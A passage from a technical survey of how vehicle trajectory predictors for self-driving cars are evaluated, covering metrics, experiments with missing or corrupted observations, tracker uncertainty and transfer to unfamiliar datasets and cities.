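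A joint score over a whole city junction therefore partly depends on how many independent vehicles are present. It also gives equal weight to a car about to merge into the ego vehicle's path and to one driving away two streets back. A planner does not need the correct combination of movements for every vehicle.

Not all planners use joint forecasts. Bouzidi and colleagues describe a common type that uses only the most probable path for each surrounding vehicle. With such a planner, a better joint distribution helps only if it changes those paths.

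These objections weigh against scoring every vehicle together, but they don't apply to the merge example. Waymo's interactive benchmark avoids most of the difficulty by scoring one labelled pair at a time. However, its organisers choose the pairs using the complete recording, which shows them which two vehicles affected each other. A car on the road has to infer this from what it has observed so far. Reporting joint errors for interacting pairs and marginal errors for all other vehicles would address both sides' concerns, but it would give each network two scores to rank by.

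### What a small error can hide

An open-loop test is a good way to find out whether an input or a design choice helps, because it runs every version of a network on the same tracks and changes nothing else. Such tests showed that neighbouring vehicles matter a lot in a Californian traffic jam but hardly alter the distance error on a German motorway, and that VectorNet gained from adding a map. These comparisons are fairly reliable when they use the same data and horizon and the difference is well above the errors in the labels.

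Displacement error on recorded traffic gives limited guidance about which predictor to put in a car. Da and colleagues ran predictors with a planner in 9,059 scenarios based on real traffic and compared each predictor's average displacement error with how well the simulated car drove. The two were only weakly related.

One proposed score changes with the situation. A small network estimates how critical a scene is, and the score depends mainly on distance from the true path on a calm motorway but more on how widely the predicted paths spread at a busy junction. The spread is the average of √det Σ over all vehicles and moments, where Σ is the combined covariance matrix of a set of Gaussians fitted to the predicted positions. √det Σ is proportional to the area of an ellipse around the forecasts.

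A planner can treat a wide spread of predicted paths as a warning that the van may pull out. However, the formula for spread doesn't use what any driver did, so a network could raise its spread by adding paths that lead off the road. The term for distance from the true path has to prevent this, but it has the least weight in critical scenes, where an absurd path would do the most harm.

Errors for single vehicles can also hide mistakes that build up along a line of cars. When a driver brakes lightly, the next driver may brake a little less or a little more. If each brakes a little more, the disturbance grows until someone at the back has to stop. Wang and colleagues point out that a predictor can have low errors for every car and still make such a wave grow unrealistically. They compare the fluctuations in speed of two vehicles in the same lane:

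A = (size of the fluctuations of the vehicle behind) / (size of the fluctuations of the vehicle ahead)

If the ratio A is above 1, the disturbance grows. The method computes this ratio for all pairs in a five-vehicle line and runs a similar check on fluctuations of different frequencies. Training penalizes the network whenever it predicts a growing disturbance. On highD, disturbances grew beyond a small tolerance in only 0.65% of the network's forecasts.

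A training penalty that makes disturbances die out along a line of cars may not improve a network's forecasts. Disturbances do grow in real traffic, which is how jams form without an accident or roadworks, and NGSIM deliberately recorded congestion as it built up. A network trained to make every wave die out may forecast gentle braking at the back of the line when the real driver is about to stop. The penalty makes sense for designing a cruise control, which should calm the traffic behind it, but a self-driving car at the end of the line needs to predict what the drivers ahead will do, including when they overreact.

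## Experiments that remove or corrupt observations

Motorway datasets are recorded by cameras whose view lorries cannot block, and in Argoverse 2 only vehicles with complete tracks are scored. To test predictors on incomplete or inaccurate data, researchers delete or distort part of these recordings and measure how much the prediction error grows. The rest of the scene stays the same, so any increase in error comes from the damaged input.

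### How observations go missing

When a self-driving car predicts the movements of a van behind a lorry, its data may be incomplete or wrong in several ways. The van may have just come into sensor range, so its track is only half a second long. It may have passed behind another vehicle and reappeared, leaving a gap in its track. If it stays out of sight too long, the tracking software may treat it as a new vehicle when it returns and fail to link it to its earlier positions. The sensors may have missed the lorry, so the van's track is complete but the data don't include the reason it braked. Or the sensors may detect both vehicles but place them slightly wrong.

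| What happens | What the predictor receives | Usual imitation in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The van enters sensor range | A short track | Delete the oldest seconds of history |
| The van disappears and returns | A track with a hole | Delete positions in the middle, then interpolate |
| The tracker restarts the van's track | A short track and an old one that stops | None in common use; deleting the oldest seconds imitates only the short track |
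| The sensors miss the lorry | Nothing at the lorry's position | Delete one neighbour's whole track |
| The detector misplaces the van | A complete track with errors | Add random noise |

A tracker can also swap the identities of two vehicles, which is worse than a gap because one vehicle's track then contains the other's movements. *RealTraj* (2024), which presents a predictor for pedestrians, lists earlier methods for handling perception errors. Eight deal with missed detections and five with identity switches. None deals with errors in position, and none covers more than one kind of fault.

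### Short histories

In *Recover to Predict*, Zhou and colleagues tested two predictors, QCNet and the newer DeMo, on shortened histories from Argoverse 2. Both normally receive 5 seconds of history, but in these tests they received only the latest 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds. One version of each predictor was trained only on 5-second histories, and the other on histories as short as those in the test. The table gives minADE and minFDE in metres, with six predicted paths per target.

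| History | QCNet, trained on 5 s | QCNet, trained on matching length | DeMo, trained on 5 s | DeMo, trained on matching length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.900 / 1.526 | 0.741 / 1.293 | 0.861 / 1.533 | 0.675 / 1.318 |
| 2 s | 0.777 / 1.338 | 0.734 / 1.279 | 0.700 / 1.358 | 0.661 / 1.296 |
| 3 s | 0.752 / 1.296 | 0.730 / 1.276 | 0.671 / 1.306 | 0.660 / 1.293 |
| 4 s | 0.725 / 1.252 | 0.726 / 1.267 | 0.662 / 1.288 | 0.659 / 1.287 |
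| 5 s | 0.726 / 1.253 | 0.726 / 1.253 | 0.658 / 1.278 | 0.658 / 1.278 |

Cutting the history from 5 seconds to 1 raised QCNet's minADE by 24% and DeMo's by 31%. But the versions trained on 1-second histories received exactly the same test inputs and did nearly as well as the full-history versions. They had no extra information about the target, so their advantage must come from training. The share of the loss caused by the mismatch between training and test inputs is therefore

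(0.900 − 0.741) / (0.900 − 0.726) = 91%

for QCNet, and 92% for DeMo by the same calculation. For minFDE the shares are 85% and 84%.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TaPD* that the typical size and spread of a network's internal values change with the length of the history, which is one likely cause of errors on shortened histories. Their predictor therefore keeps separate settings for each length in the layers that rescale those values. Attention probably adds to the problem, because when 40 of 50 time steps are removed, the remaining ten get the weight that training had spread over all 50.

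Four of the five seconds may still be useful, because matched training recovered less of the lost accuracy on Argoverse 1. When Zhou and colleagues cut that dataset's history from 2 seconds to half a second, leaving five positions, matched training reversed only 61% of the increase in QCNet's minADE and 64% of the increase in DeMo's. Some of the difference between the datasets may arise because Argoverse 2 supplies a velocity and heading with every position, whereas Argoverse 1 supplies only positions.

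A car on the road has to estimate velocity from its own noisy measurements. Suppose each measured position is off by 20 centimetres, independently of the others, and the target holds a steady speed. A straight line fitted through 1 second of positions, at ten a second, gives the speed to within about 0.22 m/s, which adds 1.3 metres of error to a 6-second forecast. With 5 seconds of positions, the speed error falls to 0.02 m/s and the added forecast error to about 12 centimetres. A long history therefore helps more with a live tracker than with a dataset that supplies clean velocities.

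The scores are also averages, which can hide large errors on a few targets. After matched training, both predictors still had a minFDE 4 centimetres worse with 1 second of history than with 5. If one target in fifty accounted for the whole difference, the predictions for those targets would end 2 metres further from the true position, enough to turn a hit into a miss. This might happen with a car that has stood still for the last second, because it may be parked or may have just stopped to give way, and only the earlier seconds would show which.

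A slow drift towards the lane marking 3 seconds ago might also raise, from 20% to 60%, the predicted probability that the van pulls out, without changing any of the predicted paths. This would leave minADE and minFDE unchanged.

Differences of a centimetre or two in the table may be chance. At 4 seconds, the QCNet trained on matching histories had a minFDE of 1.267 metres, slightly worse than the mismatched version's 1.252. At 1 second, matched training failed to recover 1.5 centimetres of minADE, which is no larger than that difference. The experiment does show that most of the average loss of accuracy on clean data comes from testing a model on a history length it was not trained on, and that retraining removes this loss.

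Finally, the cut applies to every vehicle in the scene at once. This is more like a perception system that has just restarted than a van entering sensor range, because the vehicles around the van would still have long tracks.

### Gaps in the middle of a track

Liao and colleagues removed 3, 5 or 8 frames near the middle of the 3-second history, keeping its start and end. They did this only in the test data and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. At the usual five frames a second, the gaps last 0.6, 1.0 and 1.6 seconds. The test simulates a vehicle that disappears briefly and is recognised as the same vehicle when it returns. The table gives the RMSE at 5 seconds, in metres, for their transformer (CITF) and two older networks.

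| Predictor and dataset | Complete | 3 frames missing | 5 missing | 8 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional social pooling, NGSIM | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.97 | 5.34 |
| BAT, NGSIM | 3.62 | 3.67 | 3.84 | 3.98 |
| CITF, NGSIM | 2.82 | 2.95 | 3.31 | 3.51 |
| CITF, highD | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 1.72 |

CITF had the lowest error on NGSIM in every column. Liao and colleagues add that its advantage grows as more data go missing, but for forecasts 5 seconds ahead its lead over BAT shrank from 80 centimetres on complete histories to 47 with 8 frames missing. Their claim holds for forecasts 1 second ahead, where BAT was better on complete data and CITF was better with 5 or 8 frames missing.

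The largest gap quadrupled CITF's error on highD but raised it by about a quarter on NGSIM. Interpolation may be the reason. The positions on either side of an 8-frame gap are 1.8 seconds apart. If a driver brakes at a steady 1 m/s² throughout, the interpolated track holds a constant speed between those positions and then drops by 0.9 m/s in a single step. Halfway through the gap, it is 40 centimetres off. highD's positions are so accurate that its training data contain very few jumps of this kind, while NGSIM's contain many. If this explanation is right, much of the increase on highD comes from a mismatch with the training data, as in the short-history tests.

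*Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) avoids this mismatch by retraining its predictor, PRIME, and two purely learned predictors on damaged tracks. PRIME generates feasible paths with a motion planner and ranks them with a network. For each training track, the researchers drew a drop rate between 0 and 60% and deleted positions at random. They filled each gap with the nearest tracked position and added a *mask*, an extra input that marks whether a position is real or copied. Without a mask, a copied position looks like a vehicle that has stopped.

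After this retraining, the learned predictors still depended on long tracks more than PRIME did. PRIME's planner builds physically possible paths from the target's current state, so it depends less on past observations.

Random deletion, however, makes short gaps. With 60% of positions missing at random, the average gap is 2.5 steps, or a quarter of a second at ten positions a second. The chance that all ten positions in a given second are missing is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%. The latest position was also always kept, so every target was visible at the moment of the forecast.

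### Unseen neighbours

Removing a neighbouring vehicle from the input can harm predictions more than removing part of a track. *Graph-Based Spatial-Temporal Convolutional Network for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared the two on NGSIM. One test removed some points from several tracks and filled the gaps with a smooth curve, and the other deleted one randomly chosen vehicle. Deleting the vehicle raised the RMSE much more for forecasts of 3 to 5 seconds. A smooth curve can restore most of a damaged track, but nothing in the input indicates where a deleted vehicle was.

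Because the deleted vehicles are chosen at random, the average loss is probably smaller than the loss when an influential vehicle is missing. The average includes deletions of cars two lanes away, which affect the van much less than the lorry directly ahead.

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) isolates the ambiguity between an unseen vehicle and an empty lane. The study used highD to predict whether a driver would keep lane, move left or move right within the next 4 seconds, based on the target vehicle's velocity and acceleration and the distance and relative speed of up to six neighbours. highD represents an empty position as a neighbour 250 metres away with no difference in speed. If software fills in the same values for a hidden neighbour, the input is the same as for an empty position, as it is in the social-pooling grid.

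The team then hid neighbours at random and compared ways of filling in the missing values, using two classifiers. One was a set of decision trees trained partly on data with hidden neighbours, and the other was a Gaussian mixture trained only on complete data. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the share of cases classified correctly, calculated separately for lane-keeping, left changes and right changes and then averaged.

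| Treatment of hidden neighbours | None hidden | 40% hidden | 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, "no vehicle" values | 94.3% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| Decision trees, average values from training | 94.4% | 93.8% | 92.4% |
| Decision trees, last observed values | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Gaussian mixture, hidden values left out | 89.8% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Gaussian mixture, target's own motion only | 91.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

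Using "no vehicle" values lowered the overall score by only 2.3 points, but the losses fell where it matters whether a neighbour is hidden or absent. With 80% of neighbours hidden, the trees missed 10.2% of left lane changes, up from 6.2%. Drivers on German motorways overtake on the left, usually because the vehicle ahead is slower. A classifier that mistakes a hidden slower vehicle for open road loses the main clue that the driver behind it will pull out.

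Two features of the design kept the losses small. The target's own motion was always available, including its exact sideways speed measured by drone, and this was the most informative input. Hidden neighbours also reappeared quickly. In one version, the software hid each neighbour independently in every frame, so at an 80% hiding rate a neighbour reappeared after 0.2 seconds on average. In a more realistic version, each neighbour was hidden for an average of 1 second and visible for a quarter of a second in between. Carrying the last value forward works well over such gaps, because even at a relative speed of 5 m/s, a 1-second-old distance is only 5 metres out of date. This method cannot be used for a lorry that the sensors have never detected, because it has no earlier value.

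The Gaussian mixture uses *marginalisation*, which needs no filled-in values. For each manoeuvre, the model describes how likely any combination of the 16 inputs is. If some inputs are missing, it adds up the likelihood over every value they could have had:

P(seen | manoeuvre) = ∫ P(seen, hidden | manoeuvre) d(hidden)

Marginalising a Gaussian over hidden inputs only requires deleting their rows and columns from the mean and covariance. A Kalman filter follows the same principle when it skips the update for a missing measurement. For the Gaussian mixture, marginalisation was more accurate than every method of filling in the missing values, but decision trees that used the last observed values were more accurate still at every level of missing data.

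The Gaussian mixture also performed better as more neighbouring vehicles were hidden. Gaussian mixtures are hard to fit with many inputs, and hiding some of them made this one easier to fit. A classifier whose performance hardly drops when data are missing may have made poor use of the complete data.

Kılınç and colleagues also removed the target's own motion. To bridge the blackout they used a filter that carries the probability of each manoeuvre I from one frame to the next:

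P(I now) ∝ P(observations | I now) × Σ P(I now | I before) P(I before)

When observations are missing, the first factor drops out and the earlier belief fades gradually. During a blackout, the mixture's accuracy was roughly 65% without memory of earlier frames and about 85% with a memory of 3.2 seconds.

### Inferring hidden road users

The ambiguity would largely disappear if the input marked which parts of the road were out of view. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026) do this with Waymo's data in *Don't double it*. At each moment of the 1-second history, they draw rays outward from the ego vehicle and mark whatever lies behind another object as hidden. Their network, MatchInformer, then places candidate points every 1.5 metres in the hidden area. For each point, it predicts whether a car, cyclist or pedestrian is there and where that road user will go in the next 4 seconds.

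An earlier network, SceneInformer, trained with a penalty 50 times larger for missing an occupied point than for marking an empty one. It learned to mark whole clusters of points around each likely vehicle. At the usual threshold, only about one marked point in 54 was really occupied, which would give a planner dozens of imaginary vehicles. MatchInformer pairs each real road user with exactly one point during training, choosing the pairs that minimise

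cost = λ₁ × distance − λ₂ × probability of the right type

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. A point slightly off target still earns credit, and duplicates count as false alarms.

When Rothenhäusler and colleagues raised the probability that nearby road users block the view from 0 to 100%, MatchInformer's minADE rose from 0.24 to 0.40 metres for visible road users and from 0.78 to 0.88 metres for hidden ones. Forecasts for visible road users probably worsened because parts of their histories and some of the vehicles they react to were hidden.

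Finding hidden road users is harder than forecasting their movements. The paper scores how well networks find them using the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 2 metres of leeway, MatchInformer scored 0.40 when views were clearest and 0.28 when they were most blocked, while SceneInformer scored 0.27 and 0.18. In one of the two published scenes, both networks failed to mark a car that had never been visible. They did better with cars that had recently disappeared, whose last speed and heading narrow down where they can be.

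### Imputation, distillation and stepwise recovery

The simplest remedy for short histories is to train one network on all the lengths it may receive. Researchers have also adapted distillation, training the network so that its internal representation of a short history resembles that of the full one. Several methods use the DeMo network and the same Argoverse 2 data, so their results are comparable. The table gives minFDE in metres, combining figures from Zhou and colleagues and from Fan and colleagues.

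| Method | 1 s of history | 5 s of history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo trained on 5 s only | 1.533 | 1.278 | 0.255 |
| Separate network for each length | 1.318 | 1.278 | 0.040 |
| DTO: distillation from a full-history network | 1.307 | 1.265 | 0.042 |
| FLN: one network adjusted for each length | 1.262 | 1.231 | 0.031 |
| LaKD: distillation between lengths | 1.262 | 1.232 | 0.030 |
| CLLS: similar descriptions for all lengths | 1.258 | 1.223 | 0.035 |
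| TaPD: distillation and reconstructed history | 1.203 | 1.153 | 0.050 |
| PRF: stepwise recovery | 1.183 | 1.142 | 0.041 |

With every remedy from the second row down, the scores for short and long histories still differ by 3 to 5 centimetres. The newer methods do better with 1 second of history largely because they do better with every length. Most of their benefit seems to come from richer training, and the remaining gap may be close to how much the missing four seconds would improve this score.

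TaPD, Fan and colleagues' method, trains one network on all five history lengths. Training moves the network's description of each history towards its description of the next longer one, so the description of a 1-second history moves towards that of a 2-second history. The longer history's description stays fixed during each comparison so that errors from short inputs cannot spread to it. A second network then reconstructs the missing past from the remaining positions, the map and the other vehicles.

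Fan and colleagues added these parts one at a time. With 1 second of history, minFDE was 1.318 metres with separate networks, 1.289 with one shared network, 1.216 after adding distillation and 1.203 after adding reconstruction of the past. The last step adds little because the reconstructed past is computed from the same short input as everything else, so it contains no new evidence. Fan and colleagues write that it restores context specific to the vehicle, but a network can only infer that a car now turning left probably slowed down beforehand. It cannot recover whether this particular driver hesitated. The best of six reconstructions was on average 0.38 metres from the true past, but on the road the true past is unavailable, so the best one cannot be identified.

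Training on the right history lengths mattered more. When Fan and colleagues left 1- and 2-second histories out of training, the error on 1-second histories was 1.313 metres, about the same as for a separate network. Including 2-second histories reduced it to 1.274 metres, and including both reduced it to 1.203. So a developer needs to train on tracks as short as the shortest the car will use.

PRF, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, recovers the history in steps of 1 second. Each step takes the description F of the current history and produces one for a history a second longer:

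F(longer) = g ⊙ F(shorter) + r

Here g is a gate like those in an LSTM, and r is a learned estimate of what the missing second would have added. A 1-second history passes through four such steps. During training, another component, which the car does not need when it drives, reconstructs the missing positions from the new description. This trains the model to include information about those positions in the description.

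With 1 second of observed history, PRF had a minFDE of 1.241 metres when it recovered the missing history in four steps, compared with 1.275 in one step. Adding training examples helped more. Each recording normally yields one example, but because PRF accepts short histories, the same recording can also provide examples that start forecasting after 2, 3 or 4 seconds. Including these reduced the error from 1.241 to 1.183 metres and improved full-history forecasts by about as much.

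Recovering missing history slows the forecast. On a fast graphics card, PRF needed 0.14 seconds per scene with the full history and 0.27 seconds with only 1 second of history. Zhou and colleagues describe the added time as modest, but at ten updates a second the slower forecast would arrive nearly three updates late, and the delay would be longest for vehicles that had just appeared.

### Forecasts from real detectors and trackers

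All the experiments described so far start from clean tracks. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) identifies two problems that arise when the input comes from a real detector and tracker. Detected positions drift away from the vehicle, which distorts its apparent motion. The tracker also outputs only the most likely grouping of detections, even when another is almost as likely.

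Most predictors discard the perception system's uncertainty estimates and treat the most likely position as exact. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, found that this makes forecasts overconfident. They gave the predictor the uncertainty of each position and added a training term that penalises forecasts whose spread does not match it. The forecast uncertainties then matched the actual errors better. With these forecasts, a planner might leave a 3-metre margin instead of 1 metre beside a vehicle that the sensors barely detect.

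Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, extend this to the question of which detection belongs to whom. For each possible detection k, they compute a weight wₖ from how well it fits the track, a position mₖ and a covariance Cₖ, which describes the uncertainty of that position. The predictor receives the combined position m and covariance C:

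m = Σₖ wₖ mₖ

C = Σₖ wₖ Cₖ + Σₖ wₖ (mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ

The second sum grows when plausible detections lie far apart. If one candidate for the van has a weight of 0.7 and another, a lane away, has 0.3, the second sum adds a sideways standard deviation of 1.6 metres. The combined position lies about a metre from the likelier candidate, close to the lane marking, where there may be no vehicle. The large covariance indicates to the network that this position is unreliable.

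They also trained on noise that behaves like tracking errors. Trackers smooth their output, so an error at one moment tends to persist into the next. The team generated errors n with

n(t + Δt) = n(t) − θ n(t) Δt + σ √Δt ξ

where ξ is fresh random noise, σ sets its size and θ sets how quickly old errors fade. This matters because independent errors largely cancel out over a long history, whereas a persistent one can look like a manoeuvre. If the tracked position of a lane-keeping van slides half a metre to the left over a second, it has the sideways speed of a slow lane change. In a final step, the network learned to match the forecasts of a teacher that had received the clean tracks.

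On two sets of surveillance video with real tracker output, the method improved the accuracy of the forecasts and their uncertainty estimates. The videos showed pedestrians, and Da Silva Martins and colleagues did not address missing positions or completed identity switches. The result supports passing the tracker's uncertainty on to the forecasting model, but the improvement may not be the same size for vehicles.

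Another option is to forecast without a tracker, which avoids errors from broken tracks. Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, trained a network to detect objects at their future positions from lidar data and then trace each one back to its current position. Several future positions can lead back to the same vehicle, which gives it several possible futures. The approach was more accurate overall than the alternatives they tested.

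Forecasting from a system's own detections makes scoring harder, because displacement error can be calculated only for vehicles the system has detected. A system that misses the difficult ones can therefore have a lower error. Peri and colleagues (2022) built simple baselines that exploited weaknesses in the standard scores, and proposed a single measure that counts both missed vehicles and bad forecasts. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) still called for a realistic benchmark that includes detection and tracking errors.

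### How artificial gaps differ from real ones

Real gaps are caused by conditions in the traffic scene. For *LoRFT*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) recorded 22 sites on Chinese expressways with fixed roadside cameras and ran a standard detector and tracker on the video. Tracks broke up or ended early mainly in the distance, where vehicles were small and blurred, although people could still follow the same vehicle from frame to frame. Staff checked 6,601 tracks by hand and restored the missing parts. Overhead recordings such as highD largely avoid this failure, and deleting observations from highD at random spreads the gaps evenly over near and distant vehicles.

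The cameras were far less sharp than a self-driving car's sensors, so the exact distances would differ. But a self-driving car also loses track of distant vehicles first, and at motorway speeds those are the vehicles whose movements it most needs to predict early.

Occlusion is even less random. An ego vehicle takes 2.7 seconds to pass a 16-metre lorry at a relative speed of 6 m/s, and a car on the lorry's far side can stay hidden for most of that time. The typical gap in random-deletion tests lasts a fraction of a second. One lorry may also hide several neighbours at once, whereas the highD study hid each one independently. A vehicle can even hide part of itself, as in a 2023 Cruise crash, where the rear section of an articulated bus hid its front.

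The short-history and dropped-frame tests keep the target vehicle's latest position, so they do not cover a van that is still hidden behind a lorry when the forecast is made.

Real occlusion also provides evidence about where a hidden vehicle is. If the van vanishes as the lorry moves in front of it, it is almost certainly still in the strip of road that the lorry hides, because the sensors would detect it anywhere else. MatchInformer made some use of such evidence. In one scene, it correctly gave a low probability to vehicles in a hidden area that had been visible and empty a moment earlier, while SceneInformer filled the same area with cars that did not exist. When software deletes positions at random, the gaps carry no such information, so training on them does not teach a network to use it.

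Some of these differences make prediction harder in traffic than in the tests and others make it easier, so an experiment with deleted data does not give a reliable upper or lower limit on how much accuracy a model would lose in traffic. Long gaps, hidden lorries and broken identities make prediction harder, while a well-designed system can use the geometry of an occlusion as information. Even MatchInformer's hidden road users come from Waymo's logs, which omit anyone the recording car never detected.

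## Tests in unfamiliar scenes

Deleting part of a recording changes what the predictor receives, but the roads and the drivers stay the same. A car in use also meets roads and drivers that are missing from the training data. Engineers call any difference between the training data and the data met in use *distribution shift*. It can affect either factor of the joint probability of inputs X and futures Y:

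P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) changes when the inputs look different, as with a five-armed roundabout, positions from a new make of lidar, or a towed pickup that points one way and travels another. P(Y | X) changes when road users respond differently to the same scene. In Taiwan, a scooter rider who wants to turn left may ride straight across the junction, stop at the far corner and go left when the lights change. A network trained in Pittsburgh would probably predict that the rider will keep going straight, and more recordings from Pittsburgh would not correct this error.

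### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison. They converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's data to a common format and trained three networks on each: MTR, another transformer called Wayformer, and the much smaller AutoBot. Every network received 2 seconds of history, so differences in history length could not affect the comparison, and forecast 6 seconds of vehicle movement. The table gives MTR's brier-minFDE.

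| Training data | Examples | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable. On Waymo data, the network trained on nuScenes had three and a half times the error of the network trained on Waymo. On nuScenes data, the Waymo-trained network had only slightly more error than the nuScenes-trained one (3.10 against 2.86).

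Part of the Waymo dataset's advantage is its size. When Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on the full dataset, its score on nuScenes was 0.37 worse than that of an AutoBot trained on nuScenes. With 30,000 examples from each dataset, the gap grew to 1.04, but Waymo's data still transferred best, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the variety of Waymo's data, which contain about twice the share of turns.

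Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, asked whether such losses are predictable. They trained a reduced version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. A separate network, trained on all the datasets, turned each scene into a list of 32 numbers, and the team fitted a Gaussian to each dataset's lists. They then measured how poorly the training dataset's Gaussian covers the test dataset's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

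D(test ‖ train) = ln(σ_train / σ_test) + [σ_test² + (μ_test − μ_train)²] / (2σ_train²) − ½

Suppose two datasets have the same mean, but one varies three times as widely as the other. The divergence D is 0.65 for training on the more varied dataset and testing on the less varied one, and 2.90 for the reverse. For training on Waymo's data and testing on nuScenes, the divergence was 358, compared with 36,602 for the reverse. The losses in the table differ in the same direction.

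Across the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between the divergence and the prediction error was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical ordering. The ratio of the two datasets' average speeds alone had a correlation of 0.62 with the error. Errors in metres tend to be larger in fast traffic even for a network trained there, so part of the correlation may reflect how hard each test set is. The method needs recordings from the new place, so it can help a developer choose training data for a city but cannot provide a warning when a car first arrives there.

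### Between motorways

Geographic distance is a poor guide to how similar motorway datasets are. In Westny and colleagues' analysis, highD overlapped with two other German datasets, but both American NGSIM roads were closest to AD4CHE, a Chinese dataset.

A low error on highD is also a poor guide to the error on NGSIM. Wang and colleagues trained the platoon network described earlier only on highD, then tested it unchanged on 4,000 five-vehicle examples from each NGSIM road. Its average speed errors were 1.32 and 1.25 metres per second. An LSTM-based network that had been the most accurate on highD had errors of 3.34 and 3.72. An error of 3.5 m/s throughout the 3-second forecast puts a car's predicted position more than 10 metres from its true one.

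*Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) tested a network trained on NGSIM at a Chinese expressway merge filmed by drone. Without retraining, the average error was 4.12 metres over 1 second and 10.78 metres over 3 seconds. The researchers then retrained the network on 70% of the 1,041 vehicles recorded at a second Chinese site. The errors at the first site, which was still absent from the training data, fell to 0.87 and 2.52 metres.

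Differences in driving probably did not cause the original errors. The forecasts were off by an average of 7.08 metres after 1 second, while a car making an emergency stop at 8 m/s² is by then only 4 metres short of where it would have been at constant velocity. The network must have badly misestimated the vehicles' current speeds. A mismatch in units, sampling rate or normalisation would cause this, and a little retraining would fix it.

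### Differences in driving and differences in recording

Converting datasets to a common format removes only some of the differences in how they were recorded. In nuScenes, each vehicle's position is labelled twice a second. Bouzidi and colleagues explain that the converter UniTraj uses interpolates observations to a common rate. At ten positions a second, four out of five nuScenes positions are therefore estimates. A network trained on them may learn that vehicles move more smoothly than they do.

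Datasets also differ in how hard their chosen targets are to predict. Feng and colleagues measured each target's difficulty by the error in a Kalman filter's forecast of its position 6 seconds ahead. The easiest group, with errors below 10 metres, made up about 24% of targets in Waymo, 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. A network trained on nuScenes is therefore tested on harder examples in Waymo's data, even if drivers in both places behave alike.

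Changing the city within one dataset keeps the recording method nearly the same. Feng and colleagues did this with nuPlan, a large collection of driving logs, using 10,000 examples per city. The table gives AutoBot's brier-minFDE.

| Training city | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

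Testing in a new city raised the score by 0.5 to 2.5. In the equal-sized comparison between datasets, the increases ranged from 1.0 to 3.7, so real differences between places probably account for much of the loss. Feng and colleagues attribute the Singapore network's weak results to left-hand traffic, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Boston network did worse in Pittsburgh, where people also drive on the right, than in Singapore.

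Place also affects prediction within a single country. *HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses drone recordings of six sites in Taiwan, where scooters outnumber cars. When MTR was trained and tested on random parts of the recordings, its error (brier-minFDE) was 0.44. The error rose to 1.17 at sites missing from the training data. It was 0.42 when MTR was trained on the morning rush and tested on the late morning, though quieter traffic may have been easier to predict.

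An MTR trained on Waymo's data scored 6.71 on the Taiwanese recordings. The unfamiliar sites account for about 0.7 of the difference from 0.44. The rest, more than 5, comes from other differences, including the mix of road users and the view from above.

Transfer from the drone recordings to Waymo's was far worse, at 26.49. Chen and colleagues suspect that the difference in viewpoint is the cause, because drones record nearly complete tracks and cars record broken ones. A large gap remained even when they gave MTR intention points calculated from the test dataset. Speed is another possible cause, since the training data came from busy junctions with scooters and pedestrians and included few fast cars.

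### Recorded roads with new bends

In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021), the researchers kept the traffic from Argoverse 1 and changed the shape of the road. With x as the distance ahead of the target and y as the distance to the side, they moved every point of the scene sideways:

y → y + f(x − b)

The function f is zero up to b = 5 metres ahead, so the observed history stays almost straight and the bend begins just beyond it. One choice of f makes a single turn, another makes two opposite turns, and a third makes a rippling road:

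f(u) = γ₁ [1 − cos(2πγ₂u)]

With γ₁ = 6 and γ₂ = 0.017, the road swings 12 metres sideways and back every 59 metres. Its tightest bend has a radius R of about 15 metres. The researchers slowed the target if its speed exceeded the limit set by tyre grip,

v = √(μgR)

where μ = 0.7 is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. On this road the limit is 10 m/s.

Researchers tried a range of bends in the road for each scene and kept the one that put the largest part of the predicted path off the road. On the original roads, the paths predicted by three learned models left the road in 1–2% of scenes. On the bent roads, this rose to 66% for LaneGCN, 63% for a second model and 82% for a third. A rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane never left the road, so the bends were drivable.

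Bahari and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to rely on a vehicle's past movements because, in most recordings, these show where it is going. A network can then score well while hardly using the map.

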